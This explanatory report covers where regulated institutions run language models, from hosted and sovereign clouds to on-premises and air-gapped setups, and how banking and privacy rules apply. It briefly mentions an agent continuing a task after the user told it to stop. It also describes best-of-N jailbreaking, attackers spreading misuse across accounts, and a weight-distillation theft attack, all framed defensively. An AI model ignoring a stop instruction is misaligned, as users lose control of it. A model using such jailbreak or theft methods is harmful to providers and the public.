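# Language models in banking, healthcare and government: data-residency rules and on-premises deployment

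## Where a language model runs and who can see the data

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Banks use language models to summarise customer files, hospitals use them to draft letters and clinical notes, and public bodies use them to sort and answer correspondence. Laws and regulators restrict where these institutions may keep records such as account histories, diagnoses and tax files, and who may handle or see them. A model needs to receive a file to summarise it, so an institution that wants to use one must decide whose computers the file will go to.

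A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Running a model is called inference. The computer combines the input text (the prompt) with the weights and works out an answer piece by piece. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the prompt is not stored in the model, and any copy that remains was made by the surrounding software.

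Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models. Most customers use these closed models over a network, as hosted models. Other models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download the weights and run them. An institution can run an open-weight model on-premises, on hardware it controls.

### One discharge letter, step by step

Suppose a hospital in the European Union uses an OpenAI model to draft the letter that goes to a patient's family doctor after a stay on a ward. Microsoft runs the model in a European region of its Azure cloud and publishes a fairly detailed account of what happens to the text in its systems. Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, describe how clinicians and hospital software should handle AI-drafted documents.

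1. Hospital software collects the notes, test results and medication list from the record system, ideally strips out the patient's name and other identifying details, and writes the rest into a prompt. Nakamura and colleagues advise hospitals to log the user, the time, the sources, the prompt and the output, so that staff can reconstruct an error later. *Copy: the hospital's own log.*
2. The prompt crosses the network in encrypted form. Microsoft's servers decrypt it, because an ordinary model cannot work on text that the machine cannot read.
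3. The model produces a draft. Some services save intermediate calculations so that a later prompt with the same opening runs faster. OpenAI, on its own service, may leave these in encrypted form on the processing machine for up to 24 hours. *Copy: a temporary one, as numbers and not as text.*
4. If the hospital's software uses a feature that remembers earlier exchanges, Azure saves the prompt and the draft in the same geography as the hospital's account. The hospital can delete them at any time. *Copy: the saved exchange.*
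5. A filter scores the prompt and the draft for harmful content as they pass, and stores neither. A separate system looks for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking Microsoft's terms. When it finds one it may pick out a sample of prompts and answers, which another AI model normally reviews first, again without storing them.
6. Microsoft employees may then read text that the system has flagged. For this purpose Microsoft keeps prompts and answers in a separate store in the hospital's geography, and for deployments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) the reviewers work there too. *Copy: the abuse-monitoring store.*
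7. The draft returns to the hospital. A clinician corrects it, adds what the model missed and approves it. Nakamura and colleagues warn that fluent text makes readers less vigilant, so that they overlook a "left" that should be "right" or grams in place of milligrams. *Copy: the final letter in the record system, with a log entry for the approval.*

Hospital discharge letters about overdoses, assaults and self-harm contain much of the vocabulary that harm filters are designed to detect, so misuse checks may well flag some of a hospital's ordinary text. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off the storage of samples for review and the human reading of them, though automated checks may continue.

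### Five arrangements

The hospital could have sent the same letter to different machines run by different people. The table lists the options from least to most institutional control.

| Arrangement | Weights | Readable prompt | Logs | Encryption keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, by default |
| Regional cloud | Usually the cloud company | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company, plus the hospital's own if it turns them on | Cloud company; the hospital can add its own for stored data |
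| Sovereign cloud | Separate local operator | Separate local operator | Local operator, plus the hospital's own | Hospital, local operator or an outside key-holder |
| On-premises | Hospital, or a sealed copy from the vendor | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital, for its own data |
| Air-gapped | Hospital, or the vendor's copy on the hospital's hardware | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital, for its own data |

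With the developer's own service, the company that built the model also runs it, checks the traffic and keeps the logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30 days for ordinary traffic, but up to two years for text that its classifiers flag as breaking its usage policy. Both companies offer some customers zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts or answers after processing. Customers can also ask OpenAI to store their data in one of ten regions, but in seven, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, OpenAI stores data but does not offer to run the model locally. A Canadian hospital could therefore store its letters in Canada while the model drafts them on a computer in another country.

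In a regional cloud, the model's developer usually cannot see the customer's data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies each developer's model into accounts that AWS staff run and the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither prompts nor logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The hospital can keep a full record of requests and answers under its own control, though this logging is off by default. Microsoft encrypts stored data with its own keys and lets customers add one of theirs for most features. The customer's key protects the saved exchange on disk but does not hide the letter during inference. Microsoft also offers a version in which the model's weights sit on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages, which returns much of the control to the hospital without moving any hardware.

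Azure may process data outside the region a customer selects. With the "DataZone" option, it may process a letter from a hospital in one EU country in any other EU country, and with the "Global" option, anywhere Microsoft runs the model. Both options keep only stored data in the selected region.

AWS's *Data retention* lists three recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, that customers can ordinarily use only if they let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let its staff review them. If the hospital's settings forbid this, AWS blocks the request. If a computer in another region handles a request, the retained copy stays there. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

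Under European data-protection law, the controller, here the hospital, decides why and how to use personal data and carries the main responsibility for that use. A processor handles the data for the controller and under its instructions, as Microsoft does when it runs the OpenAI model.

The data processor may be a different company from the cloud provider. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic itself runs the inference on Azure and is the data processor. In July 2026, the software news site InfoQ reported in *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* that Claude's European address on Azure was in Sweden, but the deployment was of the "Global" type, so inference could happen anywhere. The article quotes a single anonymous Reddit comment, in which a consultant says that a client, a large Dutch bank, refuses to use Claude on Foundry for this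 reason. Microsoft's documentation supports the technical point about where inference can happen. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists regional inference in Europe as available through AWS and Google but "coming soon" on Microsoft's platform.

A sovereign cloud is a rented service that its builders try to separate, legally or operationally, from foreign control. Amazon's European version opened in January 2026, according to Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. AWS's *Design approach* says that German companies set up by Amazon run it, that its staff live and work in the EU, and that its accounts and billing have no link to the rest of AWS. A hospital's discharge letter stays in the EU, along with the file names and labels the hospital gives it, but some operational data, such as system metrics, may leave. Customers can bring their own encryption keys or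 hold them in an outside key store.

Google hands operation of the service to another company. In France the operator is S3NS, which belongs to the defence and technology group Thales. According to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud*, the service should be able to run for 12 months after losing its connection to Google. A German version is on the way, and cloudmagazin (2026) reports that Thales should hold its cryptographic keys by the end of 2026. This would keep the keys out of Google's reach, but the hospital would not hold them either.

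Such a cloud may offer fewer models. The new models AWS announced for its European one in May 2026 were Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Closed models can also be offered through other providers. OpenAI (2025) announced a service for Germany's public sector through Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that uses Microsoft's Azure technology.

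For an on-premises deployment, the hospital can download an open-weight model and run it on servers inside its own network. Everything from decryption to logging then happens on those servers, and the only copies of the letter are those that hospital staff decide to keep. No outside company reads flagged text, so the hospital has to look for misuse itself. Nakamura and colleagues note that Japanese hospitals have reported using models on internal servers for medical documentation, but they think local hosting is not enough by itself, because the hospital still has to settle which employees may use which data and for what. Hospitals tend to be short of the specialised processors that models need, which pushes them towards smaller models.

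Closed models can also run on-premises, but with restrictions. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a version of Gemini for the customer's own data centre. The customer buys and maintains the machine, Google supplies and manages the software, and the data stays on the local network. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, the model runs in confidential virtual machines, a form of confidential computing, which hides data and code from whoever operates the hardware. This protects Google's weights from the hospital and the prompts from outsiders. The machine must also stay in constant contact with Google over the internet so that Google can verify that nobody has tampered with it. If contact fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, according to Google Cloud, the virtual machines shut down and the hospital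 cannot use the model to draft its letter until contact returns.

An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. Google sells an air-gapped version of the same product line, with both Gemini and its open-weight Gemma models, and states that it cannot remotely access the system or shut it down. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) announced a comparable Microsoft product, which runs large models on the customer's own hardware but is open only to "qualified customers". Both descriptions come from the sellers. For the discharge letter, air-gapping means that the record system has to sit inside the isolated network or somebody has to carry the text across. This suits a defence ministry better than a hospital, which exchanges data with laboratories, pharmacies and insurers all day.

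### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Data residency, data localisation and data sovereignty are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Data residency is the country or region where an organisation stores or processes data. Data localisation is a legal duty to keep data, or a copy of it, in a given place. Data sovereignty concerns whose laws and orders can apply to the data, wherever it is.

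If a payment company in India chooses OpenAI's Indian region and uses an OpenAI model to summarise disputed transactions, its stored data resides in India, but OpenAI may process and temporarily store the text abroad. This is because India is one of the seven regions where OpenAI offers only local storage, without local inference.

India also has a localisation rule for payment data. The Reserve Bank of India's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the rule allow companies to process payments abroad, but require them to then delete the data from the foreign systems and store it only in India. The company might therefore comply even if a foreign computer read every transaction, as long as no copy stayed abroad, though it is unclear whether the Reserve Bank would treat a model's summary as payment processing. Because OpenAI is an American company, American courts and agencies can issue orders to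 it, including for data it stores in India. So the company would have residency for its stored data and might comply with the localisation rule, but it would not have sovereignty.

### Four kinds of rule that push towards local machines

Storage mandates like India's are the most direct. They lead institutions to use local machines when no provider has a data centre in the country, or when a provider stores the main data there but leaves a cache or a flagged sample elsewhere. A regional cloud can satisfy such a mandate if every copy the rule covers ends up in the country. The hospital or bank has to check each copy, because a provider's commitment to keep data in the region may cover less than the rule does.

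Rules that limit transfers abroad still let data leave under certain conditions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows personal data out of the European Economic Area if the European Commission has accepted the destination's level of protection, or if the parties adopt safeguards such as standard contract terms, with narrow exceptions. A hospital has to account for each flow across the border, including when a support engineer or reviewer reads patient data from another continent. Running the model on its own premises removes those flows and the related paperwork. A regional cloud that keeps inference, storage and reviewers in Europe removes most of them too. Azure's standard European deployments are built this way, but its "Global" deployments are not.

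An organization that hires a cloud company to run a model is relying on an outside supplier, so outsourcing rules apply. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to state in their contracts where data is processed and, for important functions, to secure audit rights and plan an exit. Nakamura and colleagues report that health-ministry guidelines in Japan require hospitals and vendors to document each party's responsibilities across the whole supply chain.

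These rules allow cloud use, and a regional cloud can satisfy them by contract, but the effort involved pushes institutions toward running models on their own servers. A bank on a "Global" deployment cannot name a single location, a mid-sized hospital has little leverage to audit Microsoft, and leaving a closed model means rebuilding and retesting everything around another one. An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own servers already holds the weights and has far fewer suppliers to supervise. Running a closed model on-premises helps less because Google still manages the software.

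A regional cloud ordinarily cannot satisfy a ban on connecting internal networks to the internet, however carefully its operator handles the data. Classified government networks work under such bans, and South Korean banks have worked under a version of one. The model then has to run inside the internal network, where the records are kept. The on-premises version of Gemini does not qualify because it needs a constant connection to Google, so the remaining options are open-weight models and air-gapped products. A regional cloud is possible only if the regulator grants an exemption or accepts a controlled gateway or private line.

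## Four views on where regulated institutions should run language models

Most of these rules leave an institution some choice, and people disagree about how it should choose. Some hospital researchers, and companies that develop open-weight models, want the data and the model inside the institution. Cloud companies, and lately some regulators, think a hosted model is fine if the region, the contract and the encryption are right. OpenAI and Anthropic want a way to monitor how customers use their strongest models, because they think some serious misuse can't be detected from any single request. Some engineers and bank security chiefs, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, hope better technical design can remove most of the conflict. These groups overlap. For example, Mistral AI, a French developer of open-weight models, argues for local control and also sells hosted models.

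### Keep the data and the model inside

The privacy argument for on-premises deployment is that a hospital doesn't have to send data to an outside company. *OpenMedEval*, a November 2026 comparison of 172 open models on medical questions, makes a very strong version of this argument, claiming that such models "eliminate these concerns entirely" when hospitals run them behind their own firewalls. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a paper on running models efficiently on-premises, lists two advantages, "absolute data privacy" and low running costs.

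Both claims go too far. *OpenMedEval* also says hosted services "fundamentally conflict" with American and European privacy rules, but the GDPR lets a hospital use an outside processor to handle patient data, and Anthropic offers American healthcare customers a service under the kind of contract that US health-privacy law provides for.

Prompts can leak from local machines too. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) traced prompts through the software people use to run open models on their own computers, covering four model families and two consumer platforms. Loading a model file appeared fairly safe, since more than 12 million automated tests over 24 hours failed to crash the code that reads it. The overall results were mixed, though. Confidentiality also depended on how long a prompt remained in memory, what the software wrote to disk and how well it kept one program's data separate from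 another's. A hospital's IT department would presumably take more care than a home user, but it has to set up these protections itself.

An institution that holds the weights also can't be cut off from the model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that anyone who builds AI into essential services must make sure nobody can cut off access (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic suspended two models for users outside the United States after a US government directive. The French AI and Digital Council called the episode "Europe's Wake-Up Call" in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

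Mistral has a commercial interest in on-premises deployment. Mensch explained that when Mistral installs its software on a client's machines, the client pays for the hardware and Mistral charges a licence fee, plus services. Its clients include the bank BNP Paribas and the French employment agency France Travail. According to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), most customers run its models in "their own data centers and cloud environments", a phrase that also covers rented cloud accounts. Mensch also argues that Europe will spend about 10% of its payroll on AI within three to four years and shouldn't send all of that money abroad. However, he extrapolated that figure from Mistral's own spending, and an AI company is not a typical employer.

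Hospitals and banks also value a model that doesn't change. Workum, van de Sande and colleagues point out in *Bridging the gap* (2025) that an update can change how well a model performs, so a hospital that has tested a hosted model may have to test it again. With downloaded weights, the hospital decides when to update. A radiology study from October 2026, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, lists control over model versions as one benefit of local use. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers models that extract information from clinical text, adds that open models let hospitals keep full audit trails, reproduce results and check for bias.

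Institutions that run models locally usually have to accept a weaker one. In the radiology study, the open-weight models did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat. Commercial models also came first in *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, which tested answers to orthopaedic patients' questions after surgery. Workum and colleagues, intensive-care specialists in the Netherlands, would like hospitals to run models locally or on their own cloud servers, but concede that cost and infrastructure often make this unfeasible.

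Some hospitals already run language models on their own servers. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, which runs an open-weight model from Meta on a server with one Nvidia H100 processor. Of the 91 staff who completed a survey, about 60% were at least moderately satisfied with the quality of the answers, but 34 criticised it, and 12 of those mentioned false answers, such as invented references. The team that built the system also ran the survey, which did not ask staff to compare the system with a hosted model. Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, are more optimistic. In *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, they credit the Chinese developer's open models with low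 adoption costs and useful reasoning abilities.

Financial regulators have also isolated networks to keep attackers out. South Korea introduced its rule in 2013, after a cyberattack disrupted the computers of banks and broadcasters (Park, *Fighting AI with AI*, 2026), to stem threats such as hacking (The Korea Times, 2026). On this reasoning, a model should run inside the institution's network because any connection to an outside model gives attackers a possible way in, however trustworthy the provider is.

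### Use a hosted model in the right region, under the right contract

South Korea's regulator, the Financial Services Commission, has since moved a long way towards the opposite view. In August 2024 its then chairman, Kim Byoung-hwan, said the rules had been "isolating Korea from the rest of the world", according to *Network separation rules for financial firms set for easing*. The commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) announced that from April firms could use cloud software for administrative work on their internal networks without case-by-case approval if they met certain security requirements.

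By the summer the Commission was citing security as a reason to open the networks. Attackers might soon have models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, and a bank that can't connect to such a model can't use it to find its own weaknesses first. The Commission granted temporary exemptions in June. 도 (2026) reported in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*, on the Korean news site iNews24, that in the first tests the models examined millions of lines of source code within hours and performed equally well regardless of the bank staff's skill. On 1 December the Commission said it would seek to lift the rule altogether for firms with advanced security, according to *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026).

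This is decent evidence that isolation can weaken security, but the tests concern a narrow use. A bank that lets a hosted model search its code for flaws has not shown that it can safely send the model its customers' files. The Financial Services Commission made 75 firms eligible for the second round of tests but planned to choose only 15, and it requires participants to draw up internal controls to replace the separation they give up. Park reports that experts warn that lifting the rules before safeguards are ready could create new vulnerabilities. The Commission also has aims other than security, as its December announcement promised over 10 trillion won of financial support for the AI industry in 2027.

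Cloud companies, trade bodies and many economists make a broader case against data localisation. Their economic argument is that if every country requires local storage and processing, a provider has to build or rent a data centre in each one and spread the cost over fewer customers. It will serve small markets late or not at all, and customers there will have fewer suppliers and pay more. Language models make this worse because they need expensive specialised processors. Processors that serve only one country sit partly idle at night, while a global service can use them for work from elsewhere. OpenAI's regional service fits this argument, since most of its regions offer local storage but not local inference.

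Localisation rules also favour large suppliers. Mensch, a critic of the American cloud companies, told the French inquiry that Europe could not become independent of them through regulation, because only firms that are already large can absorb the cost of compliance. He was talking about technology rules in general, but his point seems to apply to localisation rules too. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a start-up can't afford to build a separate cloud for Europe.

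On security, opponents of localisation argue that a flood, a war or a long power cut could disable a country's only data centre, and that a strict law forbids the backup abroad that would help. Security teams also catch attacks by comparing activity across many countries, which is harder if the logs can't cross borders. A hospital with a handful of IT staff will probably install security fixes more slowly than a company that specialises in this work. Defenders of local storage can answer that a large cloud concentrates risk too, since one fault or break-in may affect thousands of customers. The backup argument also applies only to laws that forbid foreign copies, and many localisation rules could require a copy at home while still allowing one abroad.

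Supporters of regional hosting accept only some hosted services. Workum and colleagues would accept an outside host if the hospital encrypts the connection and has a strict contract that bars the host from keeping patient data or training on it. The provider's detailed terms also matter. Mistral, for example, now lets customers choose whether it runs their requests in Europe or the United States, but reserves the right to make limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region.

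Cloud companies are unsurprisingly enthusiastic about hosting, since they earn money from it. Doctors like Workum have less to gain and are more reluctant, but they accept hosting because the best models are closed and most hospitals can't run them.

### Keep the strongest models where their developers can watch

Anthropic and OpenAI start from the claim that a filter which checks each request separately will miss some of the worst misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A single version may look like an odd question, but hundreds together are easy to recognize as an attack. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, sophisticated attackers also spread their work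 over many sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that, even without an attacker, an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) may keep going after the user has told it to stop.

Anthropic requires 30-day data storage for its strongest models. It argues that even a bank with trustworthy employees is at risk because thieves steal business customers' login details, and that stolen accounts are hard to spot without monitoring their traffic for abnormal behaviour. Since June 2026 the rule has covered even customers who previously had zero data retention, though Anthropic has since exempted some of them.

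Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their weights private, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying. Keeping logs, by contrast, probably cost Anthropic sales, since it admits that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. This makes the safety motive for keeping logs more believable. But neither company's announcement includes the number of attacks that single-request checks missed and stored logs revealed, so an outsider can't tell how much the extra storage helps.

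Mensch disputes the developer's right to supervise, at least when the customer is an army. He told the inquiry that Mistral claims no say over how the French armed forces use its models, because the armed forces have a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. He also said that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos, though he sells a competing product. If he is right, an attacker blocked by Anthropic can use another model, so monitoring one company's traffic achieves less.

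The monitoring argument is also much weaker for open-weight models. Attackers can already download them, so a hospital that runs one gives attackers nothing new. The hospital does lose the outside check on stolen accounts and misbehaving agents.

### Let technical design settle the conflict

An institution may be able to keep its data private while the developer protects its model and detects misuse. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced schemes in which the customer holds the logs, or the keys to them, and automated checks look for misuse without the developer's staff reading the text. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," said Munish Kumar Sharma, security chief at the US bank Wells Fargo. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also includes his endorsement.

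Large banks seem to have become more open to hosted models in general. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs restricted the use of such models in 2023. By 2026, the security chiefs of Citi and Goldman Sachs belonged to an industry group that advised Anthropic on its design. However, the seller is quoting its own customers, and it was still rolling out the scheme in phases from the autumn.

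To protect the prompt while the model is processing it, which customer-held logs can't do, engineers propose attested hardware. This is a form of confidential computing in which the machine encrypts its memory and proves cryptographically which software it is running before the customer sends anything. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, this prevents a rogue administrator from reading either the hospital's prompt or the developer's weights. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* describes an "impossible trinity" of conflicting requirements: protecting the customer's data without exposing the model, leaving the model's answers unchanged, and adding only a modest amount of computing. The paper proposes a system, Talaria, meant to balance the three.

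*Position: On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes running closed models on the institution's own hardware, with access limited to authorised users. The argument starts with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on an institution's own data. To fine-tune a closed model, a bank ordinarily has to upload its records to the developer. It could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own hardware, but developers don't release the weights of their best models because criminals could misuse them. Running the closed model on the bank's hardware avoids the upload without making the weights public.

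Someone at the bank, or an intruder, could steal the model. The developer could seal all of it inside protected hardware, but Huang and colleagues consider this too expensive to run, and it makes fine-tuning much harder. They propose sealing only a small part. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 80 in the largest model they tested, and each layer has its own weights. Earlier work on small models had sealed only the last layer.

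To compare the options, Huang and colleagues played the thief. Their attacker knows how the sealed layers are built but not the weights in them, and can read the weights of all the others. The attacker fills the gap with random numbers, puts a set of 51,000 questions and tasks to the real model, and trains the copy on its answers. They measure the damage with a "distillation ratio", where *I* is the set of sealed layers:

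*R(I)* = average score of the stolen copy ÷ average score of the original

A lower ratio means a safer model. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, stood in for a closed one. Sealing only its last layer gave a ratio of 77.9%, and at least 98% on tests of commonsense reasoning. Sealing the whole model lowered the ratio to 22.8%. Sealing just the first few layers, less than 3% of the model, worked equally well, with a ratio of 21.9%. Much of that 21.9% probably comes from guessing, since several of the tests are multiple-choice and the copy scored almost nothing on school mathematics problems. Customers could still fine-tune the partly sealed model, with results within 4% of those for a fully open one.

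Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for sealing the early layers. They prove that a simplified model with infinitely many layers has a threshold depth. If the sealed layer lies before the threshold and the thief's replacement weights come from a random process such as ordinary training, the model's final output almost certainly has rank one. This means that every word ends up with the same list of numbers, apart from scaling, so the copy's output no longer distinguishes one word from another. This need not happen if the sealed layer lies after the threshold. Roughly, an earlier error does more damage because it passes through more layers. In practice, the threshold came at the fourteenth layer of a smaller Llama model but at the very start of Microsoft's Phi-2, so a developer would have to look for it in each model.

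These results are promising, but a real thief could collect more data than the attackers in the main experiments had. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* uses the example of a mid-sized hospital that makes about 648,000 requests a day. Recording one day of that traffic would give a thief more than twelve times as many examples as those attackers had. The experiments also used models from 2023, and the largest closed models of 2026 are probably very different.

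Huang and colleagues consider three other solutions. Stricter regulation of hosted services would reassure customers but not stop every breach. Splitting the model, with the early layers at the hospital and the rest in the cloud, still sends intermediate data over the network, where it may leak. They concede that better open-weight models with strong safeguards could solve the problem but doubt that developers can make enough money from them. Mistral's target of €1 billion in revenue for 2026 suggests that a company can build a business around open weights, although Mistral also earns money from licences and hosting.

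However, the middle path does not give OpenAI and Anthropic what they want. Limiting access to authorised users keeps out anonymous criminals but doesn't detect stolen logins, and a developer can't compare traffic it doesn't receive. To satisfy all three of the other camps, an institution would need the sealed layers and some version of the customer-held logs, and the developer would need a way to check those logs from outside.

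### The questions on which the views part

Each position depends on answers to the same six questions. The table gives the answer that its supporters need.

| Question | Inside the institution | Regional hosting | Developer oversight | Technical design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the law demand? | Local control, or conditions that are hard to meet any other way | Location and contract terms that a cloud company can meet | Room for the developer to keep or scan traffic | Proof of control, which keys and attestation can supply |
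| How far do foreign powers reach? | Far enough that contracts can't protect data or service | Rarely into a regional service, or with tolerable results | Not far enough to outweigh access to the best models | Only to data that they can't decrypt |
| What does local use cost in capability and money? | Little enough for the tasks at hand | Too much for most institutions | A great deal, because the strongest models are far ahead | Little, because protection barely slows the model |
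| Who can detect misuse? | The institution | The provider, with checks inside the region | The developer, across many requests | Automated checks on logs that the customer holds |
| Where are weights secure? | Anywhere, if they are already public | With a large cloud company | With the developer and a few trusted hosts | On customers' machines too, if the hardware resists theft |
| Who is accountable? | The institution, which can test and freeze the model | Institution and provider, as the contract divides the work | The developer, for dangerous uses as well as faults | Each party, for the part that it controls |

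Technical design can protect a bank's data from foreign reach much better than it can protect the bank's access to a foreign model. If a bank holds the only keys to its stored files, a foreign court that orders the cloud company to hand over the files will get nothing readable. But the keys can't stop a foreign developer from withdrawing its model. Running the model on the bank's premises may not help either if it needs constant contact with the developer, as the on-premises version of Gemini does. A bank that adopted Huang and colleagues' design would need a promise that the sealed layers would keep working without the developer's permission.

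How quickly an institution's own hardware pays for itself depends on which open model it runs and which commercial service that model replaces. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that this would take from about nine days to almost six years at 2025 prices, excluding staffing and maintenance.

An institution can also run models in different places for different tasks. A bank might summarise customer files with an open-weight model on its own servers, because a somewhat weaker model is good enough for that task. It might still send its source code to a stronger hosted model to look for flaws, because an attacker with a better model than the bank's would have the advantage.

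## What banking rules say about location, and what banks have done

Banking rules mostly don't require banks to run language models on their own machines, though many people believe they do. In the European Union, Britain, the United States and Japan, a bank may send customer data to a hosted model as long as it manages the supplier properly. India and China require some data to stay in the country, but a cloud company with machines there can usually meet that requirement. South Korea comes closest to requiring on-premises deployment because it makes banks separate their internal networks from the internet, but its regulator has been granting exceptions for generative AI since 2024.

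### A complaints desk under EU rules

The main European law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (*DORA regulation*, 2022), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It governs how they buy and rely on digital services, including hosted language models. A bank that hires an outside provider stays fully responsible for obeying financial law. DORA "does not impose a data localisation obligation", and even the most important foreign providers may serve European banks from machines outside the EU.

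Suppose a bank in Portugal wants a language model to summarise customer complaints for the employees who answer them, and picks an OpenAI model that Microsoft runs on Azure. A typical complaint contains a name, an account number and disputed payments. Often it also describes an illness or divorce that led the customer to miss instalments.

The bank first has to decide whether the summaries support what DORA calls a critical or important function. Roughly, this is a function whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. If employees read the whole complaint anyway and use the summary to save time, the bank can probably argue that the function isn't critical. This is much harder to argue if the model is also used to select which complaints reach the fraud team, since banks have legal duties to handle complaints properly. DORA requires a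 basic set of contract terms for every digital service and more terms for services that support critical or important functions.

Under the basic list, the contract has to name the regions or countries where the provider will deliver the service, process the data and store it, and the provider has to warn the bank before changing them. A provider that stores complaints in Europe and runs inference elsewhere therefore has to disclose both places. The clause requires disclosure but doesn't require the locations to be in Europe. On Azure, the bank can name one region for a standard European deployment, or the EU for the "DataZone" option. For the "Global" option, it would have to list every country where Microsoft might run the model. DORA doesn't forbid such a list, but the bank would also need a legal basis under the GDPR for each transfer out of the European Economic Area, and a supervisor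 would probably ask why it needed so many countries.

The contract must also specify whether the provider may subcontract any important part of the service, and on what conditions. For critical functions, a further EU regulation from 2025 requires the provider to announce material changes to its subcontractors in advance, so that the bank can object or end the contract. The bank also has to consider whether a long chain of companies would prevent it or its supervisor from seeing what happens to the data. The companies in that chain depend partly on the model, so a bank that picked Claude on Azure would have to examine Anthropic as well as Microsoft.

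The basic terms also require the provider to help when something goes wrong, either free or at a price set beforehand, and to cooperate with the bank's regulators. If the provider goes bankrupt or the contract ends, the bank must be able to get its data back in an accessible format. This is less of a burden for the complaints desk than for, say, an outsourced account system, because the original complaints stay in the bank's records. The bank could still lose the saved instructions and test cases that make the summaries usable, so it should keep its own copies.

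If the function is critical, the contract needs precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets. A cloud company can easily promise 99.9% availability, but it is much less likely to promise that no more than one summary in a thousand will leave out a deadline or reverse who owes money to whom. The bank will probably have to measure the error rate itself on a sample of real complaints. The provider must also give notice of developments that could materially affect its service, which seems to include retiring the model.

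The audit clause is the most demanding on paper. It must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The provider must also take part in the bank's penetration tests, in which hired specialists imitate real attackers. DORA lets the parties agree on another form of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A bank that buys a model through a standard online contract, without negotiating, may have none of these audit rights.

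The bank also needs a tested plan for leaving the service without disrupting its business or reducing the quality of what customers receive. The provider has to keep working through a transition period while the bank moves to another supplier or takes the work in-house, so under DORA the bank's own machines are one possible destination. The plan has to cover the provider failing, the service deteriorating, and the supervisor no longer being able to oversee the arrangement properly. For the complaints desk, the bank might keep an open-weight model ready, periodically run last month's complaints through both it and the current model, and check whether staff could manage with the open-weight model's weaker summaries.

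Before signing any contract for a critical function, the bank must also consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that company for other important work. Many European banks use Microsoft for email, documents and identity checks. Running a model on Azure would add to that dependence, even if the model were easy to replace.

A bank that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would avoid most of this negotiation. DORA would still apply, because it also has rules on security, testing and incident reporting for a firm's own systems. The bank would probably still have contracts for hardware maintenance and software support.

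### Oversight of cloud companies and the ECB's guide

Since a single bank can't do much to supervise Amazon or Microsoft, DORA also gives the EU's three financial supervisory authorities direct powers over the largest technology suppliers. They designate a provider as critical based on how many important firms rely on it, what a large failure would do to the financial system and how hard the provider would be to replace. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank using an OpenAI model therefore had a supplier under direct European oversight if it bought access through Azure, but not if it bought from OpenAI itself.

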